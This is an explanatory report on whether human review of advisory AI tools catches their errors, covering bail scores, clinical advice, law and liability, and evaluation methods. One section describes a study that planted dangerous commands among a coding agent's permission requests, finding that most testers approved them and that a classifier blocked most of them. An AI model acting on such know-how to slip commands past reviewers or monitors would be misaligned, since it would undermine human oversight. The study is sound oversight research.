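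In a later analysis of the Dane County trial, Imai and other researchers found that the score did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. Following the recommendation every time would have made them less accurate, so this judge was right not to defer to it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges elsewhere who could override an algorithm, and found that 90% of them were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% were more accurate. A rule that assumed all judges correct a tool's mistakes, or that none do, would therefore be wrong about some of this group.

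### Approving an agent's commands

A judge might see a few dozen scores in a day, while someone supervising a coding agent may have to approve hundreds of commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks.

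Most commands are harmless, so the 97% figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the figures to justify a change to its product. By default, a program called a classifier now reviews each command in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study, but Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands it would have blocked. The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so having a person check as well would have added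 very little.

Many users had already given up checking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

Users are 13 times as likely to reject an agent's plan as one of its commands, even though the person, the agent and the formal right to refuse are the same in both cases. People review plans more carefully because a plan comes once, in ordinary language, and concerns what they want, while commands come every minute or so in technical notation and are nearly all fine.

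### Good advice that people reject

People can misuse AI advice by rejecting it when it is correct, as well as by deferring to it too much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in three-quarters of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice but also about 28% of the correct advice, so roughly two-thirds of their overrides were mistakes.

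The AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials, so participants would have scored 75% by always following it. They followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice in only 62% to 67% of trials, depending on how much detail and explanation they got. They scored higher with more detail and explanation only because they agreed with the AI more often, including when it was wrong. If the AI had been wrong in 60% of trials, the same increase in agreement would have lowered their scores.

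Doctors also leave out good advice from AI. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 US generalist doctors wrote treatment plans for difficult outpatient cases, some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. The doctors wrote better plans when they could use GPT-5.4, but the transcripts showed that they often left out appropriate steps it had suggested. Plans that included all its suggestions would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and the AI's contributions. The scoring was strict about omissions, and some doctors may not have thought they were supposed to list every piece of follow-up advice, so not every omission would have harmed a patient.

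The oldest example is hospital alerts that warn doctors when a drug they prescribe could trigger an allergy or combine dangerously with another. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In a 2014 study of more than 157,000 alerts at outpatient clinics, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode about half. Reviewers who checked a sample of those overrides judged about half of them appropriate.

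A high override rate can be sensible. At the threshold tested in Michigan, only one in eight patients flagged by the Epic sepsis model had sepsis, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right seven times in eight. But the nurse would also have dismissed the alerts for patients who did have sepsis, the ones the alarm is meant to catch. Frequent false alarms can lead staff to dismiss alerts without looking, and then the tool influences nobody, however sensitive it was in testing.

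### Do people and AI do better together?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small loss.

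People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make its results worse. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising wrong advice. The losses came mainly from tasks that required a decision, while tasks such as writing showed signs of a gain. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

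The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so few involved modern language models. Trials since then broadly fit the pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than the doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI still did not reliably beat the AI alone. In the sepsis experiment, where the doctors were better than the AI, those who saw a single recommendation got the highest score of all, which is consistent with the meta-analysis.

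A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool should compare doctors who use it with doctors who don't, and on that measure AI advice often helps. The exemption is based on a different claim, that a person's review makes the tool's errors less dangerous. Testing that claim requires comparing the final decisions with the tool's own output. The meta-analysis suggests that review is most likely to improve on the output when the tool is worse than its user, but many vendors promise that their tools are better than the user.

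### What follows for the exemption

A regulator can infer from a tool's advisory status that somebody can reject its output, but not how often they will or whether they will reject the right outputs. Kentucky's judges and Anthropic's testers were both formally free to decide. The judges set aside most of the recommendations they got, while the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

How many errors get through depends on how often the tool is wrong and how often its users notice. Suppose one tool is wrong in 2% of cases and its users catch 10% of the errors, while another is wrong in 18% of cases and its users catch 90%. With either tool, errors go uncaught in 1.8% of cases. Improving the first tool's interface might help a great deal, while the second mostly needs a better model, but nobody would know this without measuring both rates.

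A defender of the exemption could object that many of these results come from artificial cases with planted errors, and that professionals take more care with a real patient or defendant. That is a good reason not to apply any one figure to a particular hospital or court. The objection doesn't justify the general assumption, though, because judges in Kentucky, Virginia and Wisconsin also differed in how they used the scores when making real decisions.

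The European Data Protection Supervisor says that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously, with effective human oversight to match. Someone would still have to find out how heavily people rely on it. A vendor or hospital could justify lighter duties for a particular tool by showing that its users catch most of its errors, but it would have to test the tool and its users together to show this, which it need not do under the exemption.

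## Where does the law already hold advice to account?

A US credit bureau sells reports to lenders, who decide whether to make a loan and are free to ignore the report. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 still requires the bureau to take care that its reports are accurate. Bank supervisors and aviation authorities also expect companies to test information that a person will act on, and courts have begun to rule on who pays when an AI system gets something wrong.

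### Credit reports

The FCRA covers any "consumer report", meaning information about a person's credit, character or way of life that an agency supplies for the purpose of "serving as a factor" in decisions about credit, insurance or employment. This is a much lower threshold than "a principal basis", so the Act still applies if a lender weighs the report against nine other things.

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit reporting agency must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". If someone disputes an item, the agency must investigate it free of charge, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it can't verify. A lender who refuses an applicant because of a report must say which agency supplied it and that the agency did not make the decision. So the Act requires much the same disclaimer that AI vendors rely on, but the disclaimer doesn't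 reduce the agency's duty.

A credit reporting agency can make a mistake without breaking the law, because the duty concerns its procedures. But it can't just repeat what a creditor tells it. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman in Illinois whose credit report showed a growing debt even though her card issuer had credited back the fees and interest. A federal judge let her sue three agencies for failing to investigate her disputes properly.

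Cautious wording doesn't necessarily protect an agency either. TransUnion sold businesses an alert that flagged customers as a "potential match" for people on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The alert compared only first and last names. A car dealership refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of the alert, and he sued for himself and 8,184 others with the same alert in their files. TransUnion argued that "potential match" wasn't false. In 2021 the US Supreme Court rejected that argument for the 1,853 people whose alerts TransUnion had sent to businesses. But it held that the other 6,332 could not claim damages in federal court, because nobody outside TransUnion had seen the error.

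Congress also ordered the Federal Trade Commission to find out how accurate credit reports were. The commission had 1,001 people review their reports with expert help, and published the main results in 2013. About one in five got an agency to correct at least one report, and about one in twenty had errors that could have made a loan more expensive. Many errors remained after four decades of legal duties, and counting the disputes that people filed on their own would not have revealed how many.

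### Hiring scores as consumer reports

Many employers know the FCRA from background checks. More than 95% of employers run these checks before hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (2026). In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold, whose AI scores candidates for large employers, arguing that its scores, like background checks, are consumer reports. They accuse Eightfold of secretly giving applicants a "likelihood of success" score from 0 to 5, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). The same publication's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) reports that Eightfold itself allegedly discarded low-ranked candidates before anyone saw their applications.

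The applicants don't claim that the scores are biased, so they don't have to prove discrimination. If Eightfold broke the Act wilfully, they also don't have to prove they lost money, because the Act then allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person.

Eightfold replies that it is a software company and that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses information applicants provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It also denies compiling dossiers from outside sources or selling reports. Its argument is decent if the software reads only the résumé, but weaker if Eightfold adds facts from elsewhere. Built In reports that the company's data include job boards and LinkedIn, though training a model on such data is different from putting it in an applicant's file. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2024 guidance on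 hiring scores supported the applicants' position, but the bureau later withdrew it. In July 2026 Eightfold was still asking a federal court to dismiss the case.

If the applicants win, people could see what Eightfold holds about them and correct a wrong job title or date, but disputing the score would be much harder. Someone with a 2 out of 5 can't easily prove it should have been a 4, just as Eric Loomis couldn't prove his COMPAS score was too high. Only validation could show whether the scores predict anything, but courts have mostly applied the Act's accuracy duty to facts about individuals.

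### Models in banks

Bank supervisors are more concerned with whether the predictions come true. The current US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued in April with two other banking agencies to replace a text from 2011. The guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition doesn't mention who makes the decision, so a bank should manage such software as a model whether it approves loans automatically or gives an estimate to a loan officer who then decides.

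Banks should generally validate a model before they first use it, and examine it more rigorously if it affects a lot of money or serves an important purpose. Validation includes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's estimates with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 60 of 2,000 borrowers will default, and 110 do. If borrowers default independently, chance alone would rarely produce more than 80 defaults, so the bank probably needs to recalibrate or replace the model. The agencies also expect continued monitoring and "effective challenge" from experts who are independent enough to criticise the model and senior enough to get it changed. Banks should do the same for models they buy, even if the vendor won't disclose the code.

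The word "should" matters here too, because the agencies say that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism," following a general policy they adopted in 2021. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it leaves out generative and agentic AI as too new. A bank therefore has detailed advice on testing a model that predicts whether a borrower will default, but that advice doesn't formally cover a chatbot that summarises the same borrower's file. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies, says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

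Banks lose money when a model underestimates defaults, so they have a motive for testing that many users of advisory systems lack. The agencies' definition of model risk as potential "adverse financial consequences" fits this motive. A model that wrongly turns away good borrowers costs the bank some profit, but most of the harm falls on people who will never learn of the mistake.

### Instruments in the cockpit

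Aviation authorities first consider the harm a failure could cause, even if the failure only misinforms the pilot. The artificial horizon on a cockpit display shows whether the aircraft is climbing, diving or banking. It doesn't steer, and the pilot may disregard it. But in cloud the pilot has little else to go by, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats the same wrong reading on both pilots' main displays as potentially catastrophic. Blank displays are less serious if the standby instrument works, because the pilots know to look at it.

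The manufacturer works out the worst effect that each failure could plausibly have. That effect sets a target for how rarely the failure may occur, and it usually determines the software level under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software. Each level has objectives that the developer must meet, such as tracing every requirement to a test.

| Worst effect | Target per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
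|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: may kill most people on board | At most about 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: may seriously injure or kill a few | At most about 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: significantly adds to the crew's work or cuts safety margins | At most about 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | At most about 1 in 1,000, for reference | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 |

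This system exempts some software because its failure would do no harm, not because a pilot makes the decision. It doesn't measure an error rate for the most dangerous failures. A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so nobody can observe whether software meets that target before selling it. The standard relies on rigorous development and testing instead.

The method can still go wrong if the manufacturer assumes too much of the pilot. Before the 737 Max crashes, Boeing rated an unintended activation of the flight control system involved as "major", two grades below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond promptly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react when the same fault set off several other alerts at once.

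### Three suppliers in court

These regimes require care before anything goes wrong, while courts more often get involved afterwards. AI suppliers have argued in several ways that someone else was responsible.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another, and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

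In May 2025, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Walters had been accused of embezzling money. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong, which are similar to those in vendors' terms of use, and on the fact that Riehl recognised the falsehood within about an hour and a half. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, noting its efforts to reduce such errors, and no proof that Walters had suffered any loss. The outcome could have been different if Riehl had believed the story and published it.

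The claim against Workday, a hiring-software company, tests the role of the human decision-maker more directly. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, often within minutes. He sued Workday instead of the employers. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, explains that US discrimination law also covers "any agent" of an employer, so a vendor can be liable if employers have delegated part of the hiring to it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley argue that the software disadvantaged protected groups in practice. On his account, the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin contrasted the software with a spreadsheet an employer uses to sort people by age, whose maker would not be an agent.

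Recommending a hiring decision may be enough to create liability, even without making it. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to pursue an age claim together, holding that Workday's rankings could amount to a hiring recommendation (*Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, Mealey's, 2025). In June 2026, she ruled that under California law Workday's liability doesn't depend on whether its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Workday still maintains that its tools make no hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026).

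| Case | What the supplier relied on | Did it work? | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | The chatbot answered for itself, and the correct policy was one click away | No | Decided in February 2024; Air Canada owed about C$812 in all; other courts needn't follow the ruling |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Warnings, and a reader who didn't believe the output | Yes, with other grounds | Judgment for OpenAI by a trial court, which doesn't bind other courts |
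| Mobley v. Workday | Customers make the decisions | Not so far | Both sides were still gathering evidence in July 2026, when Lin refused an early appeal; no ruling on whether the tools discriminate |

Chang would settle the hard cases by how much weight the recommendation carries. If recruiters are free to override it but almost never do, the vendor is an agent. The principle is sensible, but a low override rate alone is weak evidence, as it was for VioGén. A rejection that arrives faster than anyone could read the application is stronger evidence. Mobley's case, however, is about discrimination rather than accuracy.

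### Software as a product in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will make it easier to bring claims over defective software. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until then to write it into national law. It counts software, including AI, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A maker can also be liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply a safety update.

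Several of the rules bear on advisory systems. A maker can't exclude its liability to an injured person by contract, so a clause telling users to verify every output doesn't remove that liability. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce it either. If defective diagnostic software and a careless doctor together injure a patient, the patient can claim the full amount from the maker, who may then seek a share from the doctor. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect if one is at least likely and the technology is so complex that the claimant would struggle to prove it.

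The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover a lost job or a refused loan, so the résumé ranker's mistakes fall outside it. It may not cover pure advice either, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. Software that calculates a dose seems much more like a product than a newspaper does, but courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's home remedy counts as one.

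### Doctors and the moral crumple zone

When a patient is harmed, malpractice law usually starts with the doctor. A court asks whether the doctor's care met the standard of a competent professional, and "the software recommended it" is not a complete answer. A doctor who rejects the software's advice also takes a legal risk. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI had flagged it. In one of the two scenarios, jurors became more lenient after learning how often the AI raised false alarms. An AI's error rate can therefore help a doctor defend a malpractice claim as well as treat patients.

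Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that buys a fast and accurate system and makes its doctors "controllers" who only review the output. Because reviewing takes less time, the clinic gives them more patients, and soon they can do little but accept the system's recommendations. The doctor approved the diagnosis, but the clinic designed the work and the vendor designed the software. More than one party can be liable, but Giorgetti and colleagues warn that the doctor's share may exceed the doctor's actual role in the decision.

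Madeleine Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from accidents with the same structure. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice for that situation. In Elish's account, the crew took the blame even though they had shared control with the designers and the software.

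US law gives suppliers further protection. In most states, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, adds that AI developers can limit their liability by contract and blame the user's error when sued. The doctor then carries much of the risk but can't retrain the model or see how it performed at other hospitals. Doctors and their insurers could refuse software that lacks good evidence. That would put some pressure on vendors, though doctors employed by hospitals seldom choose the software.

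### When nobody sees the error

Liability only encourages a supplier to test if errors are likely to cost it money. For that to happen, the victim has to notice the harm, connect it to the tool, find a lawyer and win. Moffatt could notice the harm and connect it to the tool because Air Canada refused his refund and he had kept a screenshot. A patient harmed because a sepsis alarm failed to sound may not know that the hospital had one.

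Few injured patients make a claim, even when no software is involved. The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed about 30,000 New York hospital records from 1984 and found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. Suppose a tool causes 100 injuries a year, each costing the patient $50,000, and a $1 million evaluation would prevent half of them. The evaluation would save patients $2.5 million in the first year. But if only 2% of injuries end in a payment that covers the harm, the vendor would save about $50,000 that year and lose money by testing. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that one of the main reasons to regulate safety in advance, instead of relying on liability, is that wrongdoers may escape a lawsuit.

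Large group claims can change this calculation, because the potential damages give a company a strong reason to find out what its tool does. Workday has disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period the age claim covers. Under the FCRA, damages of $100 to $1,000 per person would total $100 million to $1 billion across a million applicants.

A vendor also has a reason to keep its test results private. Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. In June 2026, Law360 reported, a judge ruled that Workday didn't have to give its bias-testing data to the people suing it, because attorney-client privilege covered the data. The plaintiffs' experts can still analyse applicants' records. A company might also test less if every result could be used against it. But job applicants, employers and other vendors with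 the same fault learn nothing from a privileged test.

Liability works best for errors that soon reach someone with a reason to complain, such as a wrong refund policy. It also rewards some care, as when OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors counted in its favour against Walters. It does much less about a risk score that is ten points too high for everyone. For seven years, no Dutch offender could have sued over the swapped formulas in OxRec, because even the probation service didn't know about them until the inspectorate examined the code.

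## How can advice be measured when a person makes the decision?

Most recommendations contain or imply a claim that somebody can check, even though any harm depends on the person who makes the decision. That person may ignore the advice or have better reasons for doing the same thing, so one objection to testing advisory systems is that advice has no error rate of its own. But if OxRec estimates a 20% risk of reoffending for a group of offenders and 40% of them reoffend, the estimate was wrong whether or not any judge read it.

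The advice is in some ways the easiest part to measure. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that an evaluator can rerun an AI system on old cases, but can't find out how a loan officer who saw its advice would have decided without it.

Some advice is too vague to score, such as a suggestion to "consider further tests". Evaluators have to decide in advance what counts as correct. For example, they might count a list of five diagnoses as correct only if the true one comes first, or they might count it if the true one appears anywhere on the list. These two rules can give very different error rates.

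### Three quantities

In a review of risk tools in criminal courts, Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, separates how well a tool predicts, how it compares with human predictions, and how it changes judges' decisions. An evaluation of an advisory system needs a similar separation, between:

- the system's accuracy, or how often its output is right, whatever the person does with it
- the joint accuracy, or how often the final decision is right when the person has the output
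- the effect of the advice, or the joint accuracy minus the accuracy of the same people without the output

Vendors usually publish only the system's accuracy, and a hospital can't work out the effect of the advice from that figure.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have a condition. A tool flags 1,200 patients, of whom 300 have it, so its sensitivity is 60% and one flag in four is correct. Clinicians judge each patient before and after seeing the tool's output. They find 350 of the 500 cases alone and 365 with the tool. The table adds an assumption about how many cases of each kind the clinicians found alone.

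| Patients with the condition | Found by clinicians alone | Found with the tool | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 whom the tool flagged | 230 | 275 | 45 | 0 |
| 200 whom the tool missed | 120 | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| All 500 | 350 | 365 | 45 | 30 |

The clinicians found 45 more cases because of the tool's flags, but they also changed their minds about 30 patients whom they had correctly identified and the tool had missed. Neither the tool's own score nor the net gain of 15 cases shows these losses. The tool's sensitivity would be 60%, and one flag in four would be correct, whether the clinicians had changed their minds about none of the patients in that group or all 120.

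It isn't even clear that the tool helps overall. McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no results, ignores the patients whom the clinicians found both times or missed both times. It uses only the 45 gains and 30 losses:

(45 − 30)² ÷ (45 + 30) = 225 ÷ 75 = 3.0

If the tool made no difference on average, chance would produce a value at least this large about 8% of the time (p ≈ 0.08). Researchers usually want less than 5%, so 500 cases are too few to establish whether there is a benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of this size, the hospital would need about 1,300 cases, which means 26,000 patients. If it compared two separate groups instead of judging each patient twice, it would need about 7,100 cases.

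The hospital also has to do the same count for the 9,500 patients without the condition. The tool flagged 900 of them, and a small gain in sensitivity might not be worth several hundred needless biopsies.

### What to record

An institution can calculate all three quantities if it keeps five things for each case.

| Record | What it is for | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person's first judgement, before the output appears | Estimating what the person would have decided alone | It takes time, and in an emergency there may be none |
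| The output, the software version and whether the person saw it | Scoring the system | The log leaves out cases in which the system raised no alert |
| The final decision | Scoring the person and system together | The record shows only a signature, not what the person changed |
| The reason for any override | Telling a factual disagreement from a different priority, such as mercy for a young defendant | Staff pick the quickest option on a menu |
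| The outcome, and how anyone established it | Deciding who was right | It arrives months later, or never |

The record that institutions most often lack is the judgement a person makes before seeing the advice. Dutch probation officers, for example, entered their own conclusion only after they had seen OxRec's. In research, collecting this first judgement is standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which asked people to decide before the advice and again after it. A busy office could record first judgements for one in twenty cases, chosen at random.

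It matters whether a person makes a judgement before or after seeing the AI's output, because a judgement made afterwards is no longer independent of it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged legal cases with help from an AI. When the AI was wrong, those who judged before seeing its assessment came closer to what the testimonies supported than those who judged after. Even a judgement made beforehand only estimates how the person would do without the AI, because someone who knows that advice is coming may not try as hard.

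Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, kept enough of these records for outsiders to trace what happened to its AI's advice. In 2024 its clinicians could press a button to get a language model's comments on their notes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors compared the first note, the AI's output and the final note from 1,469 visits. They judged that 99% of the outputs agreed with local guidelines, but that 115 (8%) also contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of these recommendations. In 118 visits, the advice reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's first note. A hospital that logged only final notes couldn't have counted the harmful recommendations adopted or the risks reduced. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm from the bad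 advice. Subtracting 67 from 118 wouldn't give the net benefit, because a wrong dose of a mild drug and a missed pregnancy test aren't equally serious.

### When the decision hides the outcome

Even a complete log can lack the outcomes that matter most. In bail cases, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether that person would have come back to court if released. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

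Suppose a judge released 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them (20%) missed a court date. A tool would have released 750. The judge released 650 of those people, and 110 of them missed court. The judge detained the other 100, so nobody knows what they would have done. If all 100 had come to court, the tool's failure rate would have been 15%, and if none had, 28%. The records therefore can't show whether the tool would have done better or worse than the judge.

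An evaluator might estimate the missing outcomes for detained defendants from released defendants with the same age and criminal record. But the judge may have detained someone for a reason missing from the database, such as a threat made in the courtroom. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that many existing methods assume there are no such hidden reasons. Without such an assumption, the evaluator generally gets a range rather than a single figure, as in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026).

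Loans and jobs have the same problem. D'Amour once advised a small-loans company that wanted to test an AI on its old applications. The company could easily check the loans that its officers had approved and the AI would have refused, because it knew who had repaid. But it had no repayment data for people whom the officers had refused and the AI would have accepted, so it could not tell whether the AI would widen access to credit safely.

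In medicine, acting on a correct warning can prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat them early and prevent 20 of the cases. Only 20 of the 100 alerts are then logged as correct instead of 40, although the tool's predictions are the same.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect and found that a tool looks worse the more harm it prevents. When alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of correct alerts was about 65% off its true value. A hospital that trusted such figures might retrain or drop an effective tool. VioGén's figures may be affected too, since a guard at a woman's house may prevent the attack that would have confirmed her high rating.

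Ansari and colleagues propose adding the prevented cases back. If separate evidence shows that the extra treatment prevented 20 cases, the corrected count is 40 out of 100. The method worked well in their simulations, but it requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect. It also applies only to tools that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient and influence doctors only through alerts.

A prediction can also make itself come true. Suppose a tool wrongly predicts that a patient won't survive surgery. The surgeon decides not to operate, the patient dies of the untreated illness, and the log records a correct prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after launch while harming patients, and that a fall in its ability to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones may be a sign that it is helping them. A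 change in logged accuracy therefore means little unless we know what people did with the advice.

### Studies that recover the missing comparison

The simplest way to avoid the effects of heeded warnings is to run the system silently before launch. It makes predictions on real cases as they arrive, but the people treating the patients don't see its predictions. *The silent trial* describes a test of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model's area under the curve fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The team found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two sets of silent data.

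Silent running can catch that sort of failure before it affects anyone. It can't measure the joint accuracy or the effect of the advice, because nobody receives any. It also doesn't solve the problem of selective labels, since a judge still decides whom to release. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found no clear guidelines for silent trials and huge variation in how hospitals run them.

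To measure the effect of the advice, an institution can show it in a random half of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked out why this gets around selective labels, and applied the method to the bail trial in Dane County. Suppose a court randomly splits 2,000 defendants into equal groups:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
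|---|---|---|
| Released and returned to court | 600 | 610 |
| Released and missed court | 100 | 70 |
| Detained, so outcome unknown | 300 | 320 |

The court can't count the people it detained needlessly in either group, but it can estimate the difference between the groups. Because the split was random, about the same number in each group would have returned if released. With the score, the judge released 10 more people who returned, so 10 fewer were in jail needlessly. The judge also released 30 fewer people who missed court. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the score prevented 40 wrong decisions per 1,000 defendants. Someone who thinks a needless detention is five times as bad can multiply the 10 by five.

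This works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, and if seeing it in one case doesn't change how the judge handles the next. But people learn from advice. Penda later introduced an automatic version of its tool, which showed a red alert for serious problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of visits with a red first alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but hardly changed among those for whom the software only logged its output. If each clinician had used the tool for only half of their patients, the other half would probably have benefited too, and the tool would have looked less useful than it was. Penda avoided this by randomising clinicians instead of patients.

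Withholding advice also becomes harder to defend once staff regard it as part of normal care. A hospital that believes its alarm saves lives won't want to switch it off for random patients every year. Rare outcomes are also difficult to study. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of Penda's tool with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated risk of failure was lower with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance. Detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

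Expert review of a sample is cheaper and gives an answer sooner. For the study by Korom and colleagues, 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. But when two doctors rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement mostly makes differences between groups harder to detect, but it also makes any single error rate hard to trust. OpenAI, which supplied the model and paid for the study, also had its own models rate the notes. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings, perhaps because it gives better ratings to notes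 that another OpenAI model helped to write.

Reviewers can also mistake a better note for better care. In the randomised trial, they again preferred notes by clinicians who had the tool, although patients did not clearly do better. The trial's reviewers rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. A company could honestly advertise the 92% without mentioning the 28%, which a clinic manager would want to know.

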